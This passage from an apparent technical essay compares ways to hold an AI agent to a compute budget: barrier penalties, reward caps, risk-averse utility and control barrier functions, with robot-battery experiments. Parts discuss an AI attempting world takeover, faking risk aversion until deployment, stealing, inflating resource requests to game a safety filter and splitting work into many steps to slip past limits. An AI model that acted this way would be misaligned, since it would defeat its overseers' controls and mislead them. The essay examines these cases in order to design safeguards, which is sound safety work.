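With exact metering, a barrier keeps the agent below the limit for any finite reward, but no fixed μ or ν guarantees a given margin. A designer who always needs at least 5 hours left can move the barrier to 95 hours. With a log barrier at 95 hours and μ = 1, the agent stops 6 hours short of the 100-hour mark when an hour is worth 1 point, and just over 5 hours short when it is worth 20 or 1,000. An ordinary run then leaves 6 hours unused, compared with 22 for the inverse barrier at 100 hours and all 100 for the log barrier at 100 hours.

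The curve then governs only the hours that the owner is willing to trade. An owner might let the agent use the hours between 85 and 95 for an important result but not for a trivial one. A barrier at 95 hours with moderate strength expresses this preference well. With ν = 100, the agent stops at 85 hours when an hour is worth 1 point and at about 92 when it is worth 10. The 5 hours beyond the barrier must stay unspent, so the limit itself should exclude them.

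## Setting the penalty when spending is uncertain

Until now the heat-pump agent has known exactly how long each simulation takes. Real simulations can converge slowly and servers can hang, so an agent that plans to stop at 90 hours may stop at 94 or 97. A planner usually handles this uncertainty by computing each plan's expected penalty, but with a barrier, that expected penalty can be infinite even for a plan that never goes over the limit.

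### Averaging a barrier

Suppose the agent plans to finish with 10 hours of slack, but its last job may overrun by anything from 0 to 10 hours, all equally likely. Under the log barrier with μ = 10, the expected penalty is exactly 10 points higher than if the slack were certain to be 10 hours, because the average of ln(s) between 0 and 10 is ln(10) − 1. The agent can weigh these 10 points against its reward as usual.

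Under the inverse barrier with ν = 100, the expected penalty is infinite. Half of the runs end with 5 to 10 hours left and a penalty of 10 to 20 points. A quarter end with 2.5 to 5 hours left and a penalty of 20 to 40, an eighth with 1.25 to 2.5 hours left and a penalty of 40 to 80, and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before but has twice the penalty, so each adds the same 6.9 points to the expected penalty, and there are infinitely many bands. Under the log barrier, the expected penalty is finite because the penalty rises by only a fixed amount from one band to the next while the probability halves.

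Sampling possible futures can easily fail to reveal that the average is infinite, because only one run in 36,000 ends within a second of the limit, and without those runs the average is only 105 points. A planner that uses sampling gets a finite estimate, which tends to rise by about 23 points each time the number of samples goes up tenfold.

The choice of barrier makes less difference to the agent's behavior than these averages suggest. If the agent planned for less than 10 hours of slack, some runs would go over the limit and both expected penalties would be infinite, so it plans for at least 10 hours however much an hour is worth. When an hour is worth 1 point, it plans for 15.8 hours under the log barrier and 16.2 under the inverse barrier. When an hour is worth 100 points, it plans for 10.0 and 10.1 hours.

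A barrier makes the agent reserve enough hours to cover the longest possible delay. This works well if the longest delay is ten hours. But the reserve doesn't depend on how likely that delay is, so if one simulation in a million hangs for 60 hours, the agent has to keep at least 60 hours free in every run.

### When every plan carries some risk

Many delays have no firm upper bound. Suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, so longer delays are rarer but never impossible. An agent that leaves one hour of slack goes over the limit in 37% of runs. If it leaves 50 hours, its chance of an overrun is less than one in a billion trillion.

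*Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition of the log barrier, which is infinite everywhere outside the limit. By that definition, both plans have an infinite expected penalty, because any chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite. A program that compares them finds a tie and may take whichever plan it evaluated first. If the program estimates the penalties by sampling, its choice depends on luck. With 1,000 samples, a plan that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an overrun looks safe 37% of the time and infinitely bad the rest. CBF filters have a similar problem, because no action can guarantee staying inside the limit if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

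Any chance of an overrun makes the expected penalty infinite, so the agent will choose a plan with no risk however many points it must give up. Suppose it can earn a million points with a one in a trillion chance of an overrun, or leave the servers off and earn nothing. It leaves them off. It would also give up a million points to reduce the risk from one in a billion to zero, but not a single point to reduce it from one in ten to one in a billion. The owner would want the second reduction and would hardly care about the first.

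### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Philosophers have long disputed how much weight to give a tiny chance of something enormous. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

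Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three uncomfortable features. A timid theory sometimes rules out accepting a slightly lower chance of a prize in exchange for a larger prize, however large. A reckless theory favors an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain over any sure thing. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends a principle nearly the same as recklessness under the name "fanaticism".

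The same problem arises for losses, which is the version that matters for a penalty. A barrier makes an agent reckless about losses. For any certain loss, however large, and any probability, however small, there is a point so close to the limit that the agent would take the certain loss rather than accept that probability of ending there. An infinite penalty is more extreme. Beckstead and Thomas describe people who are "infinity-obsessed", who prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite one and would change their minds only if they had definitive evidence that the infinite reward was impossible. Likewise, with an infinite penalty, the heat-pump agent would start work only if it were certain that an overrun was impossible.

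Recklessness has another odd consequence, illustrated by the St Petersburg gamble. This gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite and it seems to be worth more than any prize it can pay. The inverse barrier with a random delay of up to 10 hours also has an infinite expected penalty. The agent would therefore accept a guaranteed penalty of a million points to avoid a gamble whose penalty is finite in practically every run and below 20 points in half of them.

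A bounded penalty avoids these results but makes the agent timid about losses. If every overrun carries the same penalty, for example, the agent prefers a 1% chance of a 1,000-hour overrun to a 1.1% chance of a one-hour overrun. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially hard to accept, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up. This argument is strong for suffering but much weaker for computing bills. If a hard cut-off limits how much an overrun can cost, a bounded penalty describes the owner's loss accurately.

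One might instead ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. An overrun of between 60 and 61 minutes may be too unlikely to count, and so may every other one-minute range, even if an overrun of some length is likely. Their improved version uses the chance of an outcome *at least* as extreme, and lets the extremes break ties. A risk just below the threshold still counts for almost nothing, while one just above it counts in full. Small risks also accumulate. If an agent ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 and takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of breaking the limit, it will break the limit in about 39% of runs. The threshold therefore has to apply to the whole run, as the chance constraint does.

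*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to the paradox, argues that it is not irrational for people to set the theory aside when values are huge. People can do this case by case, but a planner follows its formula, so the designer has to decide in advance where the formula stops applying and what replaces it.

### Relaxed barriers

The usual remedy is the relaxed barrier, which becomes an ordinary finite penalty close to the limit. In *A stabilizing iteration scheme for model predictive control* (2016), a relaxation parameter δ sets where the change happens. Here δ is an amount of slack rather than an overrun rate. Below that point, the quadratic with matching value, slope and curvature is

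μ { ½ [((s − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − ln(δ) }.

This barrier is finite for every slack, including negative ones. Its average is also finite for any delay with finite variance, such as the exponential delay above, so the agent can rank its plans again. Zhang and colleagues use a similar barrier with a limit on its slope. They warn that a penalty that changes abruptly near the boundary can make the learned parameters diverge during training.

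The drawback, as with predictable spending, is that the agent can find an overrun worthwhile. With μ = 10 and δ = 0.1 hours, the penalty is 738 points for finishing an hour over the limit and zero for finishing an hour under it. A 1% chance of a one-hour overrun therefore adds about 7 points to the expected penalty, so the agent would take that risk for a simulation worth 10 points more than the alternative. Reducing δ to 0.01 hours raises the penalty for the overrun to about 52,000 points, and a 1% chance of it then adds about 520. As δ approaches zero, the penalty approaches the original barrier, and the agent becomes excessively cautious again.

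Even a very large finite penalty deters little when the agent thinks an overrun is unlikely. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a penalty of 1,000,000 points has an expected value of only 100 points, so any gain above 100 outweighs it. If an overrun harms the owner as much as losing a million points would, the agent is right to accept that gain, since 10,000 such choices would earn more than a million points and cause one overrun on average. But if the designer chose a million to mean "never", the agent will still take risks the designer meant to forbid. The agent may also underestimate the chance of an overrun. If the real chance is 1 in 100, the expected penalty should have been 10,000 points.

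The largest violation that Feller and Ebenbauer calculate depends on the state the controller starts from, so a designer must calculate it for the situations the controller will face. For a budget, the largest overspend the agent would accept depends on how much it can gain, which suggests limiting the gain as well as raising the penalty.

### Capping the reward

Suppose the designer caps the total reward for a run at U points and makes sure that the agent always has a safe plan that scores at least zero. If the penalty for an overrun is F, a plan with overrun chance q has an expected score of at most U − qF. Whenever

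qF > U,

that score is below zero and the agent prefers the safe plan. A finite penalty therefore deters every plan whose overrun chance is above U/F, however large the prize. With U = 1,000 and F = 1,000,000, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A designer who starts from an acceptable overrun rate, say 1 in 10,000, can divide U by that rate to get F, which here comes to 10 million.

Below the threshold, the agent still weighs gains against the risk of an overrun. When the penalty F is a million points, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overrun carries an expected penalty of 100 points. An agent with a safe plan worth 950 points can gain at most 50 more, so it accepts a risk of at most 1 in 20,000.

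The cap also guarantees a minimum distance from the limit when spending is predictable, which no barrier could do with unlimited prizes. Under the inverse barrier with ν = 100, an agent with 10 hours of slack never drops below about six minutes if the cap is 1,000 points, or about 55 minutes if the cap is 100 points.

These guarantees require the cap to cover the total reward and everything else the agent values, because a cap of 10 points per step still allows 10,000 points over 1,000 steps. They also depend on the agent's estimate of q, as the relaxed barrier did. A cap does not make the agent stop working once it has probably succeeded. If the agent is 99% sure its design will earn the full 1,000 points, more checking can still raise its expected reward by up to 10 points, so some penalty on hours is needed to make it stop.

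Beckstead and Thomas raise two further problems for bounded values. First, when a good outcome is already near the maximum value, even an enormous improvement adds almost nothing. Suppose a coin toss decides between a very long happy life and an hour of misery. Under a bounded theory, it can be worse to lengthen the happy life from 10^10 years to 10^80 if doing so also adds one second to the misery. Second, they describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the maximum, and benefits to everyone alive add very little value. A bounded theory may therefore rank helping everyone alive if the past was good below helping a few people in the unlikely case that it was terrible.

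A capped agent could make a similar mistake. If it has almost certainly earned the full reward, it may spend its remaining hours guarding against the remote possibility that its results were lost, because that is the only case in which it could still gain much. It would also ignore the difference between a good heat pump and an excellent one if both reach the cap. Capping each run separately at least keeps past successes from making the agent indifferent to a new task.

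### Constant absolute risk aversion

A cap can also take effect gradually. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Their recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent makes the same choices between gambles however rich it already is. Its utility can never exceed 1.

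Thornley and MacAskill's proposal has a larger aim than keeping to a budget. They want AIs that turn out to have unintended goals to prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt at taking over the world. In their main example, α is 0.01, and the AI estimates a 50% chance that a takeover would succeed and a 51% chance that humans would pay what they promise. The takeover is worth at most 0.5 to the AI, however much wealth it would bring. A promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 at about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be promised more than half the universe before it preferred the payment.

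Much weaker risk aversion would also work. With α at 0.000001, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, but the AI is almost neutral about risk in everyday choices, valuing a certain $1,000 about the same as an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Both cases depend on utility having an upper bound. Without one, as Forethought points out, some possible payoff would always be large enough to make the AI rebel, whatever the odds.

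Increasing α makes an agent favor small, reliable gains over large, risky ones. Forethought warns that an overly risk-averse AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. By the formula above, an AI with an α of 0.1 would steal, while one with an α of 0.01 would cooperate. An agent with a compute budget could similarly refuse a huge gamble but take an extra hour if it was almost sure it wouldn't be caught, so its designer still needs an effective penalty for small overruns.

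CARA also has no lower bound. At an α of 0.01, a loss of 2,000 units has a utility of about −485 million, so the agent would give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one in 100 million chance of that loss. Because a tiny chance of a large loss can outweigh any gain, CARA shares the barrier's excessive caution. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that such an AI might disobey instructions that raise a small risk of catastrophe, and advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

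Part of their answer is that the AI could use its payment to make a catastrophe less bad, and it would care almost as much about this as about preventing one. An AI that is more than 90% confident that it can do this would follow instructions that multiply the risk by about ten. But if the risk starts out very low, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then need 99.9% confidence to follow it. For a budget, a simpler solution is to use F to put a lower bound on the penalty as well.

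Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks as strange as refusing 10^80 happy years to avoid a second of misery. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference seems unwise, but argue that an AI would have little reason to abandon it. The preference satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI with a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it worse off. Whether a preference is stable may matter more for safety than whether it is sensible.

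It is harder to say whether training can produce these preferences. Developers can offer an AI small gambles in training and test it on prizes of up to $100,000, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already wanted vast resources might also fake risk aversion until its developers deployed it. Forethought cites experiments by Kristina Zhang, Thornley and colleagues in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes, and it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. That is encouraging, but the models were answering questions about huge prizes and had no real opportunity to win them.

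The proposal would also fail with an AI that was nearly certain a takeover would succeed. At an α of 0.01, an AI sure of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt one only if it put its chances above 99.97%. Forethought expects the method to help mainly with less powerful systems, which could do useful safety work before such an AI exists.

### Homeostatic and concave objectives

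Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues for bounded goals on biological grounds. Homeostasis keeps quantities such as body temperature and water within a healthy range. An agent with a homeostatic goal loses points for having too much of something as well as too little, and Pihlakas argues that this lowers the stakes and so reduces the incentive for extreme actions. For open-ended goals such as profit, Pihlakas recommends concave rewards, in which each additional unit adds less than the one before. Safety goals would be soft constraints that the agent could trade off a little at first, but that would become exponentially more important as it moved further from the safe range. The argument is conceptual, and tests of language models on homeostatic tasks provide separate evidence.

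The owner could give the heat-pump agent a target efficiency instead of telling it to make the design as efficient as possible. Once the agent reached the target, it would gain nothing from another hour of simulation, so even a weak penalty would stop it. A target limits how much the agent can gain by spending more, and the owner loses little if the target is good enough.

The stakes fall only near the target, though. If the score is minus the square of the distance from the target, one more unit of progress is worth 1 point at a distance of one unit and 99 points at a distance of 50. This score could therefore lead to more overruns than an ordinary linear reward if the target is ambitious or the agent can't reach it in 100 hours. The same could happen if a fault or an outsider pushed the measured quantity far out of range. Limiting the penalty for missing the target would prevent this, but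 it would also make the agent less responsive to large failures.

The penalty should apply only to high spending, as every penalty for the heat-pump agent has so far. If the agent also lost points for using fewer than 85 hours, it would run pointless simulations to use up the remaining hours.

Concave rewards give large gains less weight, but many of them have no upper bound. Suppose a raw gain of r is worth k ln(1 + r) points, where k is a constant, and the agent faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 1,000,000-point penalty, an expected loss of 100 points. If k is 1, only a raw gain above about 10^43 outweighs the expected loss, which in practice rules out an override. If k is 10, a raw gain of about 22,000 is enough, and if k is 100, a gain of less than 2 is enough. The protection therefore depends heavily on a constant that a programmer might change just to make training run smoothly. Also capping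 the total at U removes most of this sensitivity and keeps the diminishing returns.

Pihlakas also describes a proposal by Vamplew and colleagues to rank goals by priority. The agent first satisfies its safety goals up to a set threshold and only then maximizes performance. For a budget, this amounts to a chance constraint, which limits the probability of overspending. It needs no infinite penalty or cap on reward, and the agent can still rank its plans when delays have no upper bound. But the agent gets no credit for reducing risk below the limit, so a large enough reward will still lead it to take the maximum permitted risk. Pihlakas prefers soft constraints for many safety goals, and a designer can combine the two approaches by setting a maximum risk and applying a finite penalty to any risk below it.

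## Limiting the rate of spending with a control barrier function

With a penalty, the heat-pump agent weighs hours against reward, so the margin it keeps depends on how much reward is at stake, unless the designer caps the reward or moves the barrier. A control barrier function (CBF) avoids this by limiting how fast the agent may use up its slack, regardless of the reward it expects. But the limit also blocks some spending the owner would have approved.

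### How the rule keeps h positive

The designer chooses a function h of the system's state, and the safe set consists of every state where h is at least zero. The safe set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. If h is the slack, B − c, the safe set contains every state in which the agent has not overspent, and forward invariance means that an agent that starts in one of these states never overspends.

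Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling anywhere on its edge. That condition does nothing until the agent reaches the limit. Methods from the 2000s required that h never fall at all, which for a budget would rule out any spending. The modern CBF condition lies between the two:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

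where α is a function that equals zero at zero and increases with h. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, α is zero and h may not fall.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant. Suppose γ is 0.1 per hour of clock time. With 100 compute-hours left, the agent may use 10 compute-hours per hour, so it can run ten servers at once. With 50 left, it can run five. An agent that starts with 100 compute-hours and always uses its full allowance has 100e^(−0.1t) left after t hours, which halves about every seven hours and never reaches zero. To cross below that curve, an agent would have to use compute faster than the rule allows.

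Software checks the rule at intervals, so it needs a version for separate steps:

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) h(now),

where a is the largest fraction of h that one step may use. After k steps, h is at least (1 − a)^k times its starting value, which stays positive if a is below one. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove that the continuous rule carries over to separate steps, with a equal to γ times the length of a step and an error that vanishes as steps get shorter. For a budget there is no such error, because h falls by exactly the amount spent, but steps can still be too long. Ten servers are within the rule when the run starts, but if nothing checks them for 12 hours, they use 120 compute-hours.

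### Zeroing and reciprocal forms

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, distinguish two kinds of barrier function. A zeroing barrier function falls to zero at the edge of the safe set, as slack does. A reciprocal barrier function goes to infinity there, as 1/s does. This is the same formula as the inverse barrier, but here nobody subtracts it from the reward. The rule limits how fast it may grow:

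d(1/s)/dt ≤ γs.

Working out the derivative gives a spending limit of γs³ per hour. With γ = 0.00001, the agent can again start with ten servers. But at 50 compute-hours of slack it may use only 1.25 per hour, compared with 5 under the linear rule, and at 10 hours of slack only 0.01, compared with 1. An agent that always uses its full allowance reaches 10 hours of slack after 23 hours under the linear rule and after 495 hours under the reciprocal one.

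The zeroing form gives the same behavior when α(h) = γh³, so the choice of α matters more than the choice of form. The 2017 paper introduced the zeroing form partly because infinite values cause trouble in the small computers that control machines.

### The safety filter

To find the permitted action nearest to the agent's proposal, the filter solves a quadratic program, which minimizes a sum of squares subject to linear constraints:

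minimize ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where u is the action. A computer can solve this many times a second. When the only thing to decide is how many hours to use in a step, the answer is the proposal or the allowance, whichever is smaller.

With several kinds of spending, the filter picks the permitted combination nearest to the agent's proposal. If the agent proposes 8 hours of simulation and 4 of analysis but is allowed only 9 in total, the filter takes 1.5 hours off each. The result is numerically close to the proposal but may be useless, because a simulation that needs 8 hours produces nothing in 6.5. If jobs cannot be shortened, the filter should allow or reject each one whole, and in this example it would allow only the simulation.

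Task reward does not appear in the constraint. The program can still include performance goals, as long as they have lower priority. In their 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues allow the program to miss a performance goal, with a penalty, but not to violate the safety rule. In their example of adaptive cruise control, a car slows below the driver's chosen speed behind slower traffic to keep its following distance.

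High stakes still lead the agent to use its whole allowance at every step. But it cannot use more than that, so its minimum slack depends on the number of steps, not on the stakes.

### Spending a tenth at a time

With a budget of 100 hours and a = 0.1, the agent may spend up to 10 hours in the first step, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. If it always spends the maximum, it has 10 hours left after 22 steps. Raising the value of an hour from 1 point to 1,000 cut the log barrier's margin from 10 hours to 36 seconds, but under the CBF the agent has at least 10 hours left after 22 steps at either value.

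A designer can work backward from the longest run expected and the smallest acceptable margin. To have s_min hours left after N steps,

a = 1 − (s_min / B)^(1/N).

If the agent must still have 10 hours left after 20 steps, a = 0.109. If it must still have 10 hours left after 100 steps, a = 0.023, and it can use only 2.3 hours in its first step.

Small allowances are a problem when a single action needs many hours. Suppose the heat-pump design requires a simulation that takes 15 hours and cannot be split. At a = 0.1, the filter blocks it from the first step, with all 100 hours available, and the allowance only shrinks as the agent uses hours. At a = 0.2, the agent can run two such simulations before the filter blocks a third with 70 hours left. At a = 0.5, it can run five before the filter blocks a sixth with 25 hours left.

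The filter permits a job of p hours only while the slack is at least p/a, so the slack after the job is at least p/a − p. If the shortest useful job takes one hour and a is 0.1, the agent always keeps at least 9 hours of slack, whatever the stakes and for any number of steps. This guarantee holds only if the agent cannot find shorter jobs, so a designer who needs a fixed distance from the limit should still build it into h.

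Part of the problem with large purchases is that unused allowance does not carry over. An agent that uses nothing for ten steps can still use only 10 hours in the next. The designer could instead require the slack after k steps to be at least 100 × 0.9^k, the same minimum the original rule guarantees. An agent that waits one step could then use up to 19 hours in the second, enough for the 15-hour simulation. With this change, h depends on time as well as on spending. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) develops this extension of CBFs for robots.

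The agent can also slow down so much that it doesn't finish its task. At a = 0.1, a task that needs 95 hours takes at least 29 steps, one that needs 99 takes at least 44, and one that needs all 100 never finishes. If the deadline is 20 steps away, the agent can use at most 88 hours, so a 90-hour task fails with 12 hours unused.

The rule also limits spending per step, so the agent must not be able to create steps at will. If every tool call counts as a step, an agent could make 22 quick calls in a minute and be down to 10 hours. Setting the allowance per unit of time instead of per step prevents this.

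### Reserving the cost of stopping

For h to be a CBF, every safe state must have at least one available action that satisfies the rule. Using slack alone as h may not meet this condition. If idle servers use half an hour per step and a is 0.1, then even doing nothing breaks the rule once the slack drops below 5 hours.

In *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024) distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains the states that do not break the limit now. The safe set contains states from which some course of action will keep the system from ever breaking it. An agent that has two hours left but needs three to shut down is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, because it can no longer avoid an overrun.

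In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues describe a general way to build a suitable h. The designer picks a fallback maneuver, such as braking hard, and defines h as the lowest margin the system would reach if it began that maneuver now. Under mild conditions this h is a CBF, and the fallback always satisfies the rule. Their lane-keeping function works similarly. It is the car's distance to the edge of the lane minus the distance the car would drift before it could stop moving sideways.

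For the heat-pump agent, the fallback is to save its results and shut down, so

h = B − c − K,

where K is the number of hours needed to stop safely from the current state. With 60 hours used and K = 3, h is 37 and the allowance is 3.7 hours. During the shutdown, each hour adds one to c and takes one off K, so h does not change and the filter never blocks the shutdown. The special exemption that a barrier penalty needed for those hours is therefore unnecessary.

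The formula also accounts for later work that an action commits the agent to. Suppose a two-hour job would produce files that take another two hours to save. Starting it would lower h by four, two for the job and two for the rise in K, so the filter blocks it even though two hours is well within the allowance. A fixed reserve of three hours would not account for the rise in K.

### Robots that have to reach a charger

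The closest experiments come from robotics, where the budget is the charge in a battery and stopping safely means reaching a charger.

Notomista and Egerstedt wanted robots to carry on with a task for much longer than one charge lasts. Their filter takes the motor commands that the task calls for and finds the nearest ones that keep the battery level E between a minimum and a maximum. The barrier function is

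h = (E_max − E)(E − E_min),

which is positive only between the two levels. The battery model assumes that the motors always draw full power, so the real battery drains more slowly than the model predicts. This adds a safety margin but creates a technical problem. In the model, the motor commands have no immediate effect on the battery. They change where the robot is, and its position determines whether it can charge. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore apply the rule a second time, to the quantity dh/dt + γh, which the commands do affect.

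The filter also includes a softer goal of charging fully before leaving a charger. In a simulated exploration task, adding this goal reduced both visits to chargers and deviation from the planned route. In a later test, seven wheeled robots had to spread out and watch the whole floor of the Robotarium, a remotely accessible test area of 4.5 by 3.5 meters. Measured battery levels stayed between the two bounds throughout. Coverage got worse whenever robots left to charge, and never settled at the level that robots with unlimited energy would have reached.

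The survey by Ames and colleagues describes a related run with six robots on the Robotarium, using simulated batteries. Its barrier function subtracts the cost of getting to safety:

h = E − E_min − (energy needed to reach a charger).

The robots monitored an area for longer than one charge would last, while avoiding each other and two other robots acting as moving obstacles. The program could sacrifice coverage but not the energy limit or collision avoidance. The survey documents this run only with images and a video, so the battery levels measured in the seven-robot run are better evidence that the limit held.

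The same priority appears in *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control via PDE-Constrained Optimization for Long-Duration Autonomy* (2026). Four robots, starting with simulated charges between 24% and 89%, had to match a target distribution over an area. All four stayed above the minimum charge, even though two of them were blocking another that had to recharge. The match to the target worsened while those two moved around it.

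*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) compares a CBF with a simpler rule, which none of these runs did. The paper presents a layer that sits on top of any route planner and keeps a robot within an energy budget while it explores an unmapped place. The layer's h is the budget, minus the energy used, minus the energy needed to drive back to the charger at a chosen speed, which is B − c − K in joules instead of hours.

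The planner revises the route home as the robot discovers more of the map, and a longer route could suddenly make h negative. The layer accepts a new route only if the rule still holds. Otherwise it keeps the old route and extends it to the robot's current position, which works because the robot can always go back the way it came. When h gets close to zero, a reference point starts moving along the route toward the charger, and the robot has to stay near that point.

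Fouad and colleagues tested the layer in simulated mazes 30 meters across, with a budget of 12 kilojoules and 50 randomized runs of each case. The comparison robots headed home when their remaining energy fell to a fixed share of the budget. The results depended on how fast the robots drove back:

| Return speed | Rule for comparison | Area covered with the CBF, relative to that rule | Budget violations under that rule |
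|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | Return at 60% left | 20% more | None |
| 0.5 m/s | Return at 50% left | 5% more | None |
| 0.5 m/s | Return at 30% left | 10% less | Numerous |
| 0.1 m/s | Return at 30% left | 24% less | Most runs |

Violations were much less common with the CBF than under the fixed thresholds at the slower speed, because the energy needed to get home varies. The robot's equipment draws power however slowly the robot moves, so each meter takes about 247 joules at 0.1 m/s and 88 joules at 0.5 m/s, according to the researchers' power model and ignoring turns. A robot that turns back with 30% of its budget has 3,600 joules, enough for about 15 meters at the slower speed and 41 at the faster one. In a maze 30 meters across, 15 meters is often too few. A fixed reserve of compute-hours has the same weakness if some jobs take much longer to save than others.

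The robots using the CBF got home with almost none of their budget left, as did a real rover that Fouad and colleagues sent through a set of corridors with 7 kilojoules. They count this as a success because the robots wasted no energy, but it also means that the CBF kept the robots within the limit but not away from it. An owner who wants energy left over has to set the budget below what the battery holds. The guarantee also depends on an accurate power model, since a robot that underestimates the energy needed to drive home can run out on the way.

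Unlike a battery's charge, the heat-pump agent's hours cannot be replenished. *Haptic Probing for Subsurface-Aware Force Distribution on Layered Soft Tissue* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CBFs with a budget that never refills to control a robotic hand pressing on human tissue. The budget limits how much energy the controller may add to the contact. It is divided into separate amounts for the task, for brief vibrations that test what lies under the skin, and for switching to a more cautious way of pressing. The energy remaining in each is its own barrier function, so the task cannot use up the energy set aside for the switch. A designer could protect the agent's shutdown hours in the same way. When too little energy remains for another finger to share the load, the hand presses less hard than the task requires and stays within its pressure limit. The program always has a solution because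 it can scale the requested forces down to zero, which uses no energy. An agent whose servers cost money while idle has no equivalent option, which is why its h needs the term K.

### When breaking the rule has a price

Sometimes no available action satisfies the rule, for example when a corrected meter reading shows less slack than the agent thought it had. A common remedy is to let the program exceed the allowance by some amount e and add a penalty of ½κe², where κ is a constant. Optimization papers call e a slack variable, which is unrelated to the agent's slack. The filter then always has an answer, but it again enforces the limit only through a penalty.

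Suppose the allowance is 10 hours and κ is 9. The filter balances the penalty on e against the distance from the proposal, and grants a tenth of whatever the agent requests above the allowance. A request for 15 hours gets 10.5, and a request for 60 gets 15. An agent that needs 15 hours can therefore get them by asking for 60, and training could reward it for exaggerating.

The effect of stakes is clearer when a planner subtracts the cost of e directly from task reward. An agent that considers one step at a time increases e until another hour costs as much as it earns, which happens at e = G/κ. It keeps working past the limit until its overrun reaches

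G / (κa).

With κ = 10 and a = 0.1, the overrun is 1 hour when an hour is worth 1 point and 100 hours when it is worth 100. The overrun is proportional to the value of an hour, as it was with the quadratic penalty. If the penalty for breaking the rule is proportional to e instead of e², the agent obeys the rule until an hour is worth more than the penalty per unit of e, and then has no reason to stop.

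Robots can often recover after exceeding a softened limit. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents behind a filter with limits softened in this way. On CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the lowest value of h in each episode rose above zero within 20,000 training steps. It dipped during aggressive maneuvers, when the filter used its slack variable, and then recovered. On two simulated running tasks, the filter never enforced the speed limit, which the paper links to large errors in its model. For a budget, it is better to start the shutdown routine when no action passes, because hours used beyond the allowance can't be recovered.

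A CBF can also enter the reward during training. The designer subtracts points whenever the agent proposes an action that breaks the rule, for example 5 points for each hour above the allowance. Unlike a penalty for exceeding the limit itself, this one applies from the first step, so the agent gets frequent feedback long before it reaches the limit. However, it only discourages the agent from taking an extra hour if that hour is worth less than 5 points. If the hour is worth 20, the agent still gains 15 by taking it.

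Yang and colleagues point out that such rewards do not enforce safety by themselves and are often sensitive to the size of the penalty. With a filter alone, the agent may never learn the limit and will then always depend on the filter. Their method uses both the reward and the filter during training. The agent proposes an action, the filter corrects it, the simulator carries out the corrected action, and the reward includes a term for how safe the original proposal was. This term encourages the agent to propose actions that need no correction.

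Yang and colleagues then removed the filter and ran the trained policy on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. It avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that made ordinary policies fail. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to follow a CBF rule, but nothing enforces the rule without the filter. They say that the trained policy stays safe without it, but only their experiments support this, since their proof covers only the agent with its filter running. The robot also had nothing to gain by walking into an obstacle, whereas an agent that exceeds its allowance may gain a larger reward than any it encountered in training.

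Yang and colleagues dropped the filter because a humanoid robot has little spare computing power and noisy sensors. For a budget, the filter needs only one multiplication and one comparison per step, so a designer can train with the reward term and keep the filter running after training.

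## Noise and model error in control barrier functions

A CBF filter limits the heat-pump agent's spending whatever the stakes, but only if its predictions and measurements are accurate. The proof assumes that a model predicts how far h will fall after each action, that the filter reads h exactly, that it corrects the agent at every instant, and that some available action can stop h falling too fast. All four assumptions can fail for a compute budget. A simulation may run longer than predicted, the meter may lag, the filter may check only every few minutes, and storage fees may continue after the agent has stopped everything it controls. If an error has a known maximum, the designer can subtract that maximum from h to restore the guarantee. Random charges with no maximum are harder to handle, and a published theorem about them was later found to be false.

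### Errors with a known maximum

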